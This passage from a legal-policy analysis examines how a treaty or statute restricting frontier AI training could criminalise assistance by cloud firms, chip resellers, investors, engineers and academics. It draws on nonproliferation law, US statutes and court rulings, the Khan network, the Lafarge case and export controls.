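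The Council could do this because it acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures on all UN members. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that this is quicker than making a treaty, but that the result depends on whether a monitoring committee and supportive states can secure compliance. Datan (2005) writes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the text developed into a code of conduct that the five permanent members could agree on. An equivalent for AI would need the same agreement, because any permanent member, including the United States and China, could veto it.

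The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so its main prohibition may not cover a supplier that works for a foreign government's weapons programme with that government's approval. An AI resolution with the same definition might not cover a laboratory that its own government had commissioned.

### The American statutes

US law has separate offences for different weapons. All four provisions below cover some form of help, but they describe it differently.

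| Provision | Help it covers | Fault standard | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 18, section 175 | Assisting a foreign state or any organisation to develop or acquire a biological weapon | Knowledge | Life |
| Title 18, section 229 | Assisting or inducing anyone, in any way, to develop, acquire or use a chemical weapon | Knowledge | Any term of years, or life if someone dies (the death penalty is also possible) |
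| Title 18, section 832 | Taking part in, or materially supporting, a foreign terrorist power's programme for weapons of mass destruction | Willfulness for taking part, knowledge for support | 20 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 57b | Taking part, directly or indirectly, in making special nuclear material abroad without authorisation | Willfulness, for criminal liability | 10 years, or life if the aim was to injure the US or benefit a foreign nation |

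Section 229 follows the Chemical Weapons Convention closely, but Congress left out the word "encourage". This makes it easier to distinguish a supplier from someone who only praises a weapons programme, although a person who persuades someone else to act could still be guilty of inducing them.

Section 832 is narrower because a "foreign terrorist power" means a designated terrorist organisation or a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. A person could help the nuclear programme of a country that is not on that list without committing this offence. Section 57b applies to every foreign country and does not require any link to a weapon.

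### Bond and the limits of a broad statute

A statute that copies broad treaty language can produce absurd prosecutions. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. In 2006 and 2007 she repeatedly spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front door handle. The friend usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

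The case against Bond was quite strong on a literal reading of the statute, which defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The statute exempts peaceful uses, but Bond's purpose was plainly not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), however, Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the literal reading would also cover a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar.

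The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the chemical weapons conviction, but the justices disagreed about why. Six held that Congress had not made clear that it meant the statute to cover a purely local assault, which state criminal law already handles. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the statute did cover Bond, but that Congress had exceeded its constitutional powers.

*Bond* doesn't prevent Congress from banning assistance with restricted AI development. The majority worried that applying section 229 to a local assault would upset the balance between federal and state power, but a training run with thousands of chips is a national commercial activity. The Court also left section 229 in place for serious cases such as terrorism.

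If an AI statute forbade help "in any way" and defined AI broadly, judges might exclude the most absurd applications, but a defendant could wait years for that ruling, as the defendant in Bond v. United States did for about seven. Meanwhile, a cautious university or cloud firm might refuse harmless work. A clear exemption for ordinary software would be better than relying on a court to invent one.

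### Permission to help a foreign nuclear programme

Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act is the most useful American model for dual-use technology, because a company has to work out whether the activity needs permission, not whether its customer secretly wants a weapon. The Department of Energy administers this system under Part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Part 810 covers technology and assistance, including the work of engineers and consultants. It has two main kinds of permission:

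- A general authorisation lets a company go ahead without applying. It covers most civil nuclear help for a list of approved destinations, such as France and Japan. The company usually still has to report what it is doing to the department within 30 days of starting.
- A specific authorisation requires an application and a decision by the Secretary of Energy, who must find that the activity is "not inimical" to US interests. It covers most help for countries that are not on the list, such as China. It also covers sensitive work in every country, including uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel, because both can produce material for a bomb.

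Until 2015 the department listed the countries that needed a specific authorisation. It then switched to listing the countries that did not need one, so a country that nobody has assessed is now subject to the stricter controls by default.

The rules also exempt publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. Under an AI regime with the same exemption, the academic in the invented case could publish the distributed training method without permission, but the engineer would still need permission to use it to keep the laboratory's run going.

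Prosecutors have used section 57b to punish help for a civil nuclear programme. Szuhsiung Ho, a nuclear engineer and US citizen, recruited American experts to help China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, with reactor and fuel technology. He lacked the required authorisation, and in 2017 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received two years in prison. The government did not have to prove that the work would contribute to a Chinese weapon.

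An AI version of Part 810 could give a general authorisation for routine cloud services in approved countries and require a specific authorisation for large training runs everywhere. Critics could reasonably object that specific authorisations would take too long. Nuclear exporters have long complained about slow decisions, and AI companies work much faster and sign many more contracts. A regulator would have to limit the number of activities that need specific authorisation or employ a large staff.

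### How many states have passed the laws?

The best figures on national implementing laws are for the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 31 July 2025, 166 of its 193 parties had reported some implementing law to the OPCW, but only 130 had laws covering all of the "initial measures". These measures are the minimum for every party, even those with no chemical industry to declare. The other 63 had incomplete laws or had reported none.

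| Reported to the OPCW | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parties with some implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| Parties whose law covers all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Parties whose penal law extends abroad | 122 | 132 |

Another nine parties reported in 2025 that their laws partly extended abroad. Progress on this point has been especially slow, and the number of parties whose laws fully extend abroad rose by only ten in twelve years. It is also the point that matters most for an engineer who moves to a country with weaker rules.

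Even these numbers probably overstate a little how many countries have laws, because they rely on what governments report about themselves. When a country does not reply, the OPCW usually keeps that country's previous status, and only nine of the 27 parties with no reported law answered the latest request. Twenty-five of the 27 had said at some point that they were drafting a law, but several countries' drafts have been stuck for years.

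Countries are even slower to update their rules. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add new chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents, to its most restrictive list. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had implemented the change, 12 were working on it and 99 had either not adopted the necessary measures or not told the OPCW about them.

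Similar delays would be a serious problem for compute thresholds, which would need to change much more often than a list of chemicals. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes annual reviews and expects dangerous systems to need less computing as methods improve. If countries took five years to copy each new limit into law, a cloud firm could legally sell a service in one treaty state while the same sale was a crime in another. Some countries avoid the delay for chemicals by referring directly to the convention's list in their national law. The same method would work for AI, but suppliers would need enough notice to stop before it became a crime to carry out their existing contracts.

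Compliance with Resolution 1540 is harder to measure. The committee that monitors it published its last comprehensive review in 2022. *Resolution 1540 (2004) and Proliferation Finance* (Brewer, 2024) reports that states had 88% of the possible measures in place for the prohibition on financing. Coverage was much weaker for the financing of exports and goods in transit, where only about 58% of states had adopted relevant measures.

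The 88% is not a share of states, and it may be too favourable. Brewer notes that the laws behind it mostly concern terrorist financing and sanctions on particular countries, while the resolution forbids financing certain activities by any non-state actor, whether or not that actor is on a sanctions list. A bank that reliably checks customers against a sanctions list can still lend to an unlisted company that makes weapon parts.

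One proposal would give a larger role to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Its members review one another's performance and publish the results, so governments try hard to pass. The reviews of proliferation finance now cover only sanctions on North Korea and leave out the wider duties in Resolution 1540. An AI agreement would probably benefit from similar public reviews, but they would have to test what the authorities do as well as the text of the law.

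The committee's other numbers mainly measure paperwork. By March 2023, 185 states had filed a first report with the 1540 Committee and eight had not. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, counts 157 states with a national contact point and says preparations have begun for the next comprehensive review, in 2027. A contact point is useful, but having one does not show that a country has ever investigated a supplier.

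Politics has hindered the 1540 Committee's work. At a Security Council meeting in August 2025, delegates asked for an end to the deadlock that was holding up the committee's programme and the appointment of experts, according to the UN's account. In November, more than 21 years after the Council had made the duties binding on everyone, the committee's chair praised significant progress but described full implementation as a long-term task.

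### The Khan network

The best-known test of these laws is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who led his country's uranium enrichment programme. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a subcontractor to a European enrichment company. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the form needed for reactors and bombs. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

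The network depended on private suppliers in several countries. For the Libyan order, the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering made centrifuge parts under the supervision of Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. A South African workshop built the system to feed gas into the centrifuges and collect it afterwards. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged much of the money and shipping. In October 2003 the authorities diverted the ship BBC China to Italy and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

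The consequences for the people involved varied enormously:

| Person or firm | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Designs and leadership | Confessed on television in 2004, received a pardon and spent five years under house arrest in Pakistan |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Money, orders and shipping | Four years of detention in Malaysia, without a trial |
| Scomi Precision Engineering | Centrifuge parts | No charges |
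| Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Technical supervision and components | Swiss convictions in 2012, with sentences of 50 months, 41 months and 24 months (suspended) |
| Gotthard Lerch | Planning and procurement for the gas system | German conviction in 2008, with a sentence of five and a half years |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Gas system in South Africa | Suspended sentences of 18 and 13 years |
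| Johan Meyer | Owner of the South African workshop | Prosecutors withdrew the charges after he agreed to testify |

These are light punishments for helping to supply a secret nuclear weapons programme. Urs and Marco Tinner had already served their full sentences in custody before the trial, so they did not go back to prison. Their case was complicated because they had also worked with the CIA and because the Swiss government destroyed many of the files in 2007. Governments often cared more about information and secrecy than about long sentences.

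Weak law was another reason. Scomi said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police did not find that it had broken the law. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010, so a supplier could contribute thousands of precision parts to a nuclear programme without the government having a suitable offence to charge it with.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 twelve weeks after Khan's confession, partly in response to his network. Most of the conduct took place before then, so it would be unfair to blame the resolution for these outcomes. I would not rely on prison sentences alone to stop a similar network for AI chips, because intelligence work and the interception of the ship did far more to stop this one.

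### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Like the suppliers in the invented AI case, those in the Khan network worked in different countries, each provided only part of the project, and some could plausibly claim not to know what it was for. The Malaysian factory was in much the same position as the chip reseller who is given a cover story about weather forecasting. A duty not to assist would need to cover all such suppliers, and it would be only as strong as the law where they operate.

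The comparison is weaker for the goods themselves. An unusual order for uranium centrifuge parts can stand out because few customers need them, whereas many thousands of legitimate customers need AI chips. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It and closely related to MIRI's treaty, accepts that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips and relies on the total capacity of a cluster instead.

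A ban is still possible when the goods have general uses. Chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War and is also essential for treating water. Under the chemical convention, whether a chemical is banned depends on what it is for and whether the type and quantity fit that purpose. A supplier can ask a water company about both and will usually get a convincing answer.

A developer's purpose is a much less helpful test for AI than for weapons. A laboratory may sincerely want to build a better programming assistant or discover new drugs, but supporters of a ban fear that it could create a superintelligence anyway. MIRI's allies would therefore presume a forbidden aim when unauthorised training exceeds their limits. This would make enforcement easier, but it would also treat a careless university department as if it were trying to build a superintelligence.

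There is also no agreed test for superintelligence, whereas a laboratory can identify sarin in a sample and inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium. Compute thresholds are easier to apply, but Miotti's draft treaty itself describes them as "imperfect proxies". A prosecutor could prove that a training run exceeded a threshold without proving that it was dangerous.

Frontier AI laboratories and their suppliers would also have much more reason to lobby against the law, look for exemptions or move than most chemical companies did. Those companies could accept a ban on chemical weapons because they made their money from other products. The restricted AI work, however, may be a laboratory's main business, and the laboratory may account for a large share of its suppliers' sales.

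Supporters and critics of a ban would judge the same enforcement record differently. Supporters believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be catastrophic, so a system in which a third of the parties lack complete laws would not be nearly good enough for them. Critics who think the risk is smaller may see little reason to impose such a demanding system. An agreement could reduce the problem of missing laws by starting with the few states that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, because a missing law in one of those states would do far more damage than one in a country with no relevant suppliers.

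## What counts as assistance, and what must the helper know?

A duty not to assist can cover only a developer's closest collaborators, or it can extend as far as the company that supplies the developer's electricity. Its breadth depends mostly on how the law defines help and on the fault standard, meaning the state of mind that makes a helper liable. Lawmakers can limit the damage from a broad definition by punishing only people who want the forbidden project to succeed, or from a low fault standard by covering only a few services.

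### Defining the act

The traditional approach is to prosecute helpers for aiding and abetting, which section 2(a) of title 18 of the US Code covers for federal crimes. The helper must do something to further the crime and intend to make it easier. Prosecutors don't have to convict the main offender first, but they must prove that someone committed the crime.

In English law, under sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, someone who does something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime can be guilty even if the crime never happens. Section 44 covers people who intend to help. Section 45 covers people who believe that the crime will happen and that they will be helping it, and section 46 covers those who believe that one of several crimes will happen but don't know which. A landlord who knowingly rents a garage to bomb-makers is guilty even if the police arrest them before they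 have bought any chemicals. Similar offences would be useful for restricting AI development, because the authorities would want to stop a training run before it crossed the limit, when the developer might not yet have committed the main offence.

However, what the helper expects to happen must still be a crime, so the 2007 Act is not much better than the law on aiding and abetting at dealing with foreign projects that are legal where they take place.

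The American laws on material support for terrorism make the help itself the crime. Section 2339A of title 18 punishes anyone who provides "material support or resources" knowing or intending that someone will use them for one of a long list of crimes, which includes the chemical and biological weapons offences. The maximum sentence is usually 15 years. Section 2339B bans the same kinds of support for any group that the US government has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation, with a maximum of 20 years, or life if someone dies. The defendant must know about the designation or know that the group engages in terrorism, but doesn't have to know what the group will do with the support. (In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* in 2010, the Supreme Court upheld this rule even for training in peaceful methods.)

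Both sections define support as any property or service, "including" money, lodging, training, expert advice, false documents, communications equipment, facilities, weapons, personnel and transport. The word "including" means these items are only examples, so a court can count other goods and services as support. The only exceptions are medicine and religious materials.

An AI law could follow either section. A law modeled on section 2339A would make a cloud firm guilty if it knew that a customer would use its chips for restricted training. Under a law modeled on section 2339B, the government would publish a list of forbidden developers, and the firm would be guilty if it knowingly served one of them for any purpose. The second version is much easier to obey, because a supplier can check a list in minutes. But a laboratory can set up a new company in a few days, and suppliers could deal with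 it freely until the government noticed and listed it.

### The scale of fault

Most fault standards fall on a scale from strict liability, which applies regardless of the helper's state of mind, to purpose, which is the hardest to prove.

| Fault standard | What the authorities must prove about the helper | When a chip seller would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | The chips ended up in a restricted training run, even though the buyer's forged papers would have fooled anyone |
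| Reason to know | A reasonable person with the same information would have realised | A careful seller would have seen that the order made no sense |
| Recklessness | The helper saw a substantial risk and took it without a good reason | The seller suspected the buyer and shipped the chips anyway |
| Knowledge | The helper was practically certain | The buyer told the seller about the run |
| Purpose | The helper wanted to contribute | The seller offered a discount to get the run finished |

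Legislatures don't always follow these definitions. The recklessness clause in the British draft also covers people who gave the risk too little thought, and "knowledge" in US export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable.

Courts can also treat people as having knowledge if they deliberately avoided it, which is called wilful blindness. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to look for patents without telling him about the copying. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) summarises the resulting test as requiring that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough. A cloud firm that ordered its sales staff never to ask a suspicious customer about training might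 be wilfully blind, while one that never thought of asking probably would not be.

The law must also specify which facts the helper has to know. For a restricted training run, these might include that the customer is training a model, that the run will exceed the compute threshold and that the customer has no licence. If a helper has to know all three, a firm that provides a quarter of the chips can reasonably say it did not know how big the whole run was.

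When the helper learns of the crime also matters. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justus Rosemond had taken part in a marijuana sale, and someone in his group fired a gun at the buyers as they fled. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond was not the shooter, he had aided the separate crime of using a gun in a drug deal. The Supreme Court held that he was an accomplice to that crime only if he knew about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance of walking away. An engineer who learned that a run was illegal only after it had finished would therefore not be an accomplice to it, but one who found out halfway through and kept working could be.

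Rosemond was an active participant, and the Court said it was not dealing with people who help only incidentally, such as a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal without caring how the gun will be used. Cloud firms and chip sellers are usually closer to the shop owner.

### Firms that sell to everyone

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Facebook, Google and Twitter had aided and abetted terrorism. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing, whereas the companies had offered their services to almost anyone and treated Islamic State like any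 other user.

Two years later Mexico lost a similar case against seven American gun manufacturers, which it accused of knowingly supplying the dealers who sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court had little doubt that some dealers broke the law and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, which sold to the dealers, and Mexico didn't identify which dealers were supposedly breaking the law. The manufacturers could have supervised their supply chains better, but a failure to act is rarely enough to make a company an accomplice. Although this was a civil suit, the Court applied the criminal law of aiding and abetting, so its reasoning matters for prosecutors too.

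The opinion contrasts these companies with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy convicted in the 1940s of helping a small-town doctor distribute morphine illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine over a year. It also gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and kept selling to him after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that criminal doctors were using it as a supplier.

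The newest of these rulings concerns copyright, but it is probably the most relevant to cloud firms. Sony and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that its customers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy for handling the notices, but in two years it cut off only 32 customers for repeated infringement. It cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

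In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. The majority held that a provider is liable only if it intends customers to use its service for copyright infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent in only two ways, by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or that it tailored the service to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but thought that ordinary aiding and abetting should remain a third way.

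Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells a video recorder has no further dealings with the buyer, while an internet provider has a continuing relationship with the customer and can end it. The objection is strong for AI. The chip reseller in the invented case loses control of its 1,500 chips on delivery, but the cloud firm could switch off its 2,500 on any day of the contract. If both discovered the truth after a week, it would be strange to treat them the same way.

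Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects lawyers to cite *Cox* in future disputes about errant AI. They may have trouble applying it to the largest computing contracts, though, because Cox sold a standard service to the public for a flat monthly fee. A supplier is much less like Cox if it builds a data centre for one laboratory, adjusts the hardware to that laboratory's training runs and negotiates a price for the whole package. If it also pushes the laboratory to buy more after an official warning, it starts to resemble Direct Sales.

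All of these rulings leave legislatures free to pass stricter laws. In the gun decision, the court notes that inaction can matter more when a company has an independent duty to act. An AI law that required cloud firms to check their customers would create such a duty, so a firm that failed to check would find it harder to defend itself on the grounds that it had done nothing.

If Congress wanted people harmed by a restricted AI system to be able to sue its suppliers, it would be wise to say so in the statute. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out claims that Cisco Systems had aided human rights abuses by the Chinese government. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) explains that federal courts can no longer create new private claims under the Alien Tort Statute, which victims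 had used to sue over abuses abroad. The Torture Victim Protection Act, a narrower law, does not cover aiding and abetting, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026).

### A company punished for support

The case of Lafarge, a French cement company, best shows how much further a free-standing offence can go. Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, an al-Qaeda affiliate. The payments totalled €5.59 million, about $6.6 million, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* (2026).

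In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations and agreed to pay $778 million. It was the first company to face that charge, according to MCAC's *French cement maker convicted of financing terror groups*. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions. The judges found that Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, had "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities", as *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports. They sentenced him to six years in prison and had him jailed immediately. The verdict is still open to appeal.

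Prosecutors did not have to show that Lafarge wanted anyone to die. The American offence requires only knowledge of what kind of organisation the money is going to, and the French offence covers people who provide money knowing that terrorists will use it, even if no attack follows. Under a purpose standard, Lafarge would have had a good defence, because its aim was to make cement.

The Paris court imposed the maximum criminal fine of €1.125 million, which Impunity Watch's *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria* (2026) converts to $1.32 million. The American penalty was almost 600 times as large. The French court also imposed a joint customs fine of €4.57 million on the company and four executives, which is still less than the payments themselves. A large cloud firm could treat such a sum as a business expense, although its executives would probably take the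 risk of six years in prison seriously. A fine based on turnover, as in the British draft, would avoid the problem of small fines.

Lafarge is an easy case on the question of knowledge, because Islamic State was widely known to be a terrorist group. A supplier to an AI laboratory that operates legally in its own country has no comparable warning unless a government publishes one.

### Which of the five helpers would be liable?

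In the invented case, a laboratory outside the treaty area uses 4,000 chips for a run of $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, above the treaty's limit of $10^{25}$. Suppose a treaty state has jurisdiction over all five helpers. Because the run is legal where it takes place, neither aiding-and-abetting law nor a statute like the Serious Crime Act would cover any of them. The state could cover them by extending its main ban to foreign laboratories, but a free-standing offence is simpler.

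If the offence covers anyone who supplies chips, computing, money, labour or technical knowledge for a run above the limit, whether a supplier is liable depends on the fault standard.

| Helper | Strict liability | Reason to know | Recklessness | Knowledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | Yes | Probably | Possibly | No | No |
| Chip reseller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if wilfully blind | No |
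| Investor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Academic | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No |

The cloud firm is the most difficult. It knows that it has rented out 2,500 chips for 60 days. At full speed they would perform

$$2{,}500 \times (5.184 \times 10^{6}) \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, so they would cross the limit by themselves if the laboratory used more than about 34% of their peak speed. The assumed figure is 30%, which is uncomfortably close. The firm can't know that the run is illegal, because it doesn't know the real utilisation, what the laboratory is doing or that there are another 1,500 chips. But anyone at the firm who did this calculation would see a substantial risk. If nobody did, the ordinary recklessness standard would probably not cover the firm, although the looser British version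 might.

The reseller doubted the story about weather forecasting and sold the chips anyway, which is clearly reckless. It would be wilfully blind if it thought the story was probably false and deliberately avoided checking it. The investor has read the size of the run in the plan and profits only if the laboratory succeeds. The laboratory would earn that profit through the restricted run, which weakens any argument that the investor aimed only to earn a return. The engineer's job is to make the run work, so even a standard that requires purpose would not protect the engineer.

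Only strict liability clearly covers the academic, who only published a method. This is a good reason to avoid strict liability as to knowledge, or to exclude published research from the offence.

If the laboratory moved to the treaty state, the investor and the engineer could be liable for aiding and abetting. The cloud firm and the reseller would probably still escape liability under the American rulings, even though together they supplied every chip. A supporter of a ban could fairly call that result useless, because chips are the easiest input to police. Critics could answer that a firm facing prison for what it should have suspected would turn away many harmless customers. It would make sense to require knowledge for prison sentences and to use civil fines for companies that had reason to know. The reseller would then pay a large fine, but nobody there would go to prison unless the prosecutor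 could prove wilful blindness.

### Keeping the offence narrow

The simplest way to protect small suppliers is to exempt anyone who provides less than a set amount of computing, such as $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the restricted amount. At 30% utilisation, one of the chips in the invented case would take about 410,000 hours to do that much work, so a university that lent a colleague a few machines would be exempt. But the laboratory could split its run between 15 suppliers and keep each of them below the threshold. The exemption should therefore not apply to a supplier that knows it is providing part of a larger run.

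A closed list of covered services would also help. The terrorism statutes use an open-ended list, which may be acceptable when the recipient is a group such as Islamic State. But an AI laboratory has hundreds of ordinary suppliers, and a law that covered its caterers and accountants would achieve little. A list limited to advanced chips, large computing contracts, major investments and technical staff would cover most of the assistance that matters. A minister would have to update the list as methods changed.

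Some of the definitions in the terrorism laws are worth copying. "Training" means teaching a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge. Under section 2339B, someone counts as "personnel" only if they work under the organisation's direction or control. With similar wording, an AI law would cover an engineer who works under a restricted developer's direction, but not an academic who works independently and teaches only general knowledge.

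#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that takes certain precautions, even if a customer breaks the law. American copyright law has had one for internet companies since 1998. To qualify, a provider must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It doesn't have to monitor its users, and failing to qualify doesn't count against any other defence it has.

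Cox lost this protection in 2018 because an appeals court found that it had not reasonably implemented its policy. The Supreme Court later ruled that Cox wasn't liable anyway. Justice Sotomayor complained that this ruling made the safe harbour obsolete, and the National Law Review notes that Cox's own lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing under the majority's rule. A company has no reason to pay for precautions if it is equally safe from liability without them. An AI law would therefore need a real penalty for careless suppliers before a safe harbour could change their behaviour.

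A supplier could qualify for an AI safe harbour by doing the following:

- checking who the customer is and who owns it;
- getting a signed statement of what the computing is for and how much the customer will use across all its suppliers;
- checking the customer's licence if the stated total is above the compute threshold;
- comparing actual use with the statement, and suspending the service if the two don't match.

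The total across all suppliers is the most important item in the customer's statement, because no supplier can work it out alone. The customer would commit an offence by lying about it. A supplier would lose its protection if it knew the statement was false, since otherwise suppliers could escape liability by collecting statements they knew were false.

Since September 2025, British law has made a large organisation liable if its employees or agents commit fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. ControlAI's draft could give companies the same kind of defence. The paperwork would cost small cloud firms more relative to their size than it would cost Amazon or Microsoft, so it should be required only for large contracts.

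#### Junior staff and safety work

An exemption for junior staff would be hard to define by rank. The engineer in the invented case may be fairly junior and still be the person the laboratory would find hardest to replace. Impunity Watch reports that the people convicted with Lafarge included two local security managers and two intermediaries, so the Paris court evidently didn't regard seniority as decisive. It would be better to exempt types of work that would be the same at any other company, such as cleaning, catering and payroll.

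Safety work is even harder to classify. Many people would want outside experts to test a dangerous model, even if its developer had broken the law by training it. But research on making AI safe can also make it more useful. Training with human feedback, for example, partly came out of safety research and helped turn language models into popular products. A laboratory could also describe much of its ordinary work as safety research if the law gave it a reason to.

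A vague exemption might not protect the people it is meant for. Rafiq Sabir, an American doctor, offered to treat wounded al-Qaeda fighters and argued that the exception for medicine covered him. In 2011 an appeals court held that the exception covered medicines but not a doctor's services, and upheld his conviction. An AI law that exempted "safety tools" could similarly fail to protect the people who use them.

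Advance permission would be clearer. Section 2339B lets the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, approve training, expert advice or personnel that would otherwise be illegal. An AI regulator could similarly license outside experts to test a restricted model, on condition that they send the regulator their results. Emergencies would need a separate rule, because an engineer trying to shut down a dangerous system can't wait for a licence. The Serious Crime Act has a defence for people who can show they acted reasonably in the circumstances, and a similar defence could cover that engineer.

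## Which rules already forbid helping others to build AI?

The closest existing rules are American export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad and to perform certain services. They can make it a crime to sell chips to a foreign laboratory, rent it computing power or service the machines that make its chips. But they depend on where the laboratory's owners are based and what the AI is for, and hardly ever on how dangerous the AI might become. For example, an American engineer can usually help a Swiss company train a model of any size without a licence, but needs one to help Chinese military intelligence with even a very small model.

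The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Treasury has a separate rule for investors, and the European Union has a narrower control on technical assistance.

### Work for foreign weapons and intelligence programmes

Most export controls apply to items, such as chips, but section 744.6 of the EAR regulates what "US persons" do. These are American citizens, permanent residents, people with protected status such as refugees, organisations set up under US law and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to support certain foreign activities, even if every item involved is foreign.

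The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, gives the text as of August 2026 in *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. The restricted activities involve nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical weapon ingredients, and military intelligence. The countries covered vary by activity. The control on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, while the one on military intelligence applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few others, such as Iran and Cuba.

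"Support" includes shipping foreign goods to these programmes or arranging their shipment. It also includes performing any contract, service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" one of these programmes. The rule's examples include financing, storage and conducting negotiations. An engineer who takes a job with a Chinese military intelligence agency clearly provides support, as does a broker who finds the agency an office full of servers.

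Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. Under the official definition, the authorities can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. That puts the fault standard somewhere between ordinary recklessness and ordinary knowledge. The word "may" lowers it further, because a consultant need only know that a contract may help a missile programme, not that it will.

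BIS can also notify a person, or everyone at once, that a particular activity needs a licence, but someone who already knew cannot use the lack of a notice as an excuse. A licence is rarely a realistic option, because BIS must refuse one for support that would make a material contribution to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and it applies a presumption of refusal to support for military intelligence.

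The Bureau of Industry and Security added military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The agency's proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would also have covered support for certain ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence services. The August 2026 text contains none of the additions proposed in 2024.

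Section 744.6 would do little to stop people from helping a laboratory build a superintelligence for commercial reasons, a project that supporters of a ban consider one of the most dangerous in the world. Unless the helper knows of a link to weapons or military intelligence, the section restricts help to such a laboratory no more than help to any other software company.

### The 2022 rule on Chinese chip factories

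On 7 October 2022 BIS used its power to notify everyone at once that US persons needed a licence for certain work connected with advanced chip factories in China, because that work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. The legal basis was weapons control, but BIS didn't have to show that any particular factory supplied a weapons programme.

The current version covers US persons who authorise, deliver or service foreign-made items for a factory that makes advanced chips, if the factory's owner has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For certain specialised items, they need a licence even if they don't know whether the factory makes advanced chips. Under the rule, they are expected to check public information, market data and the customer's statements, and they can ask BIS for an opinion on a specific factory.

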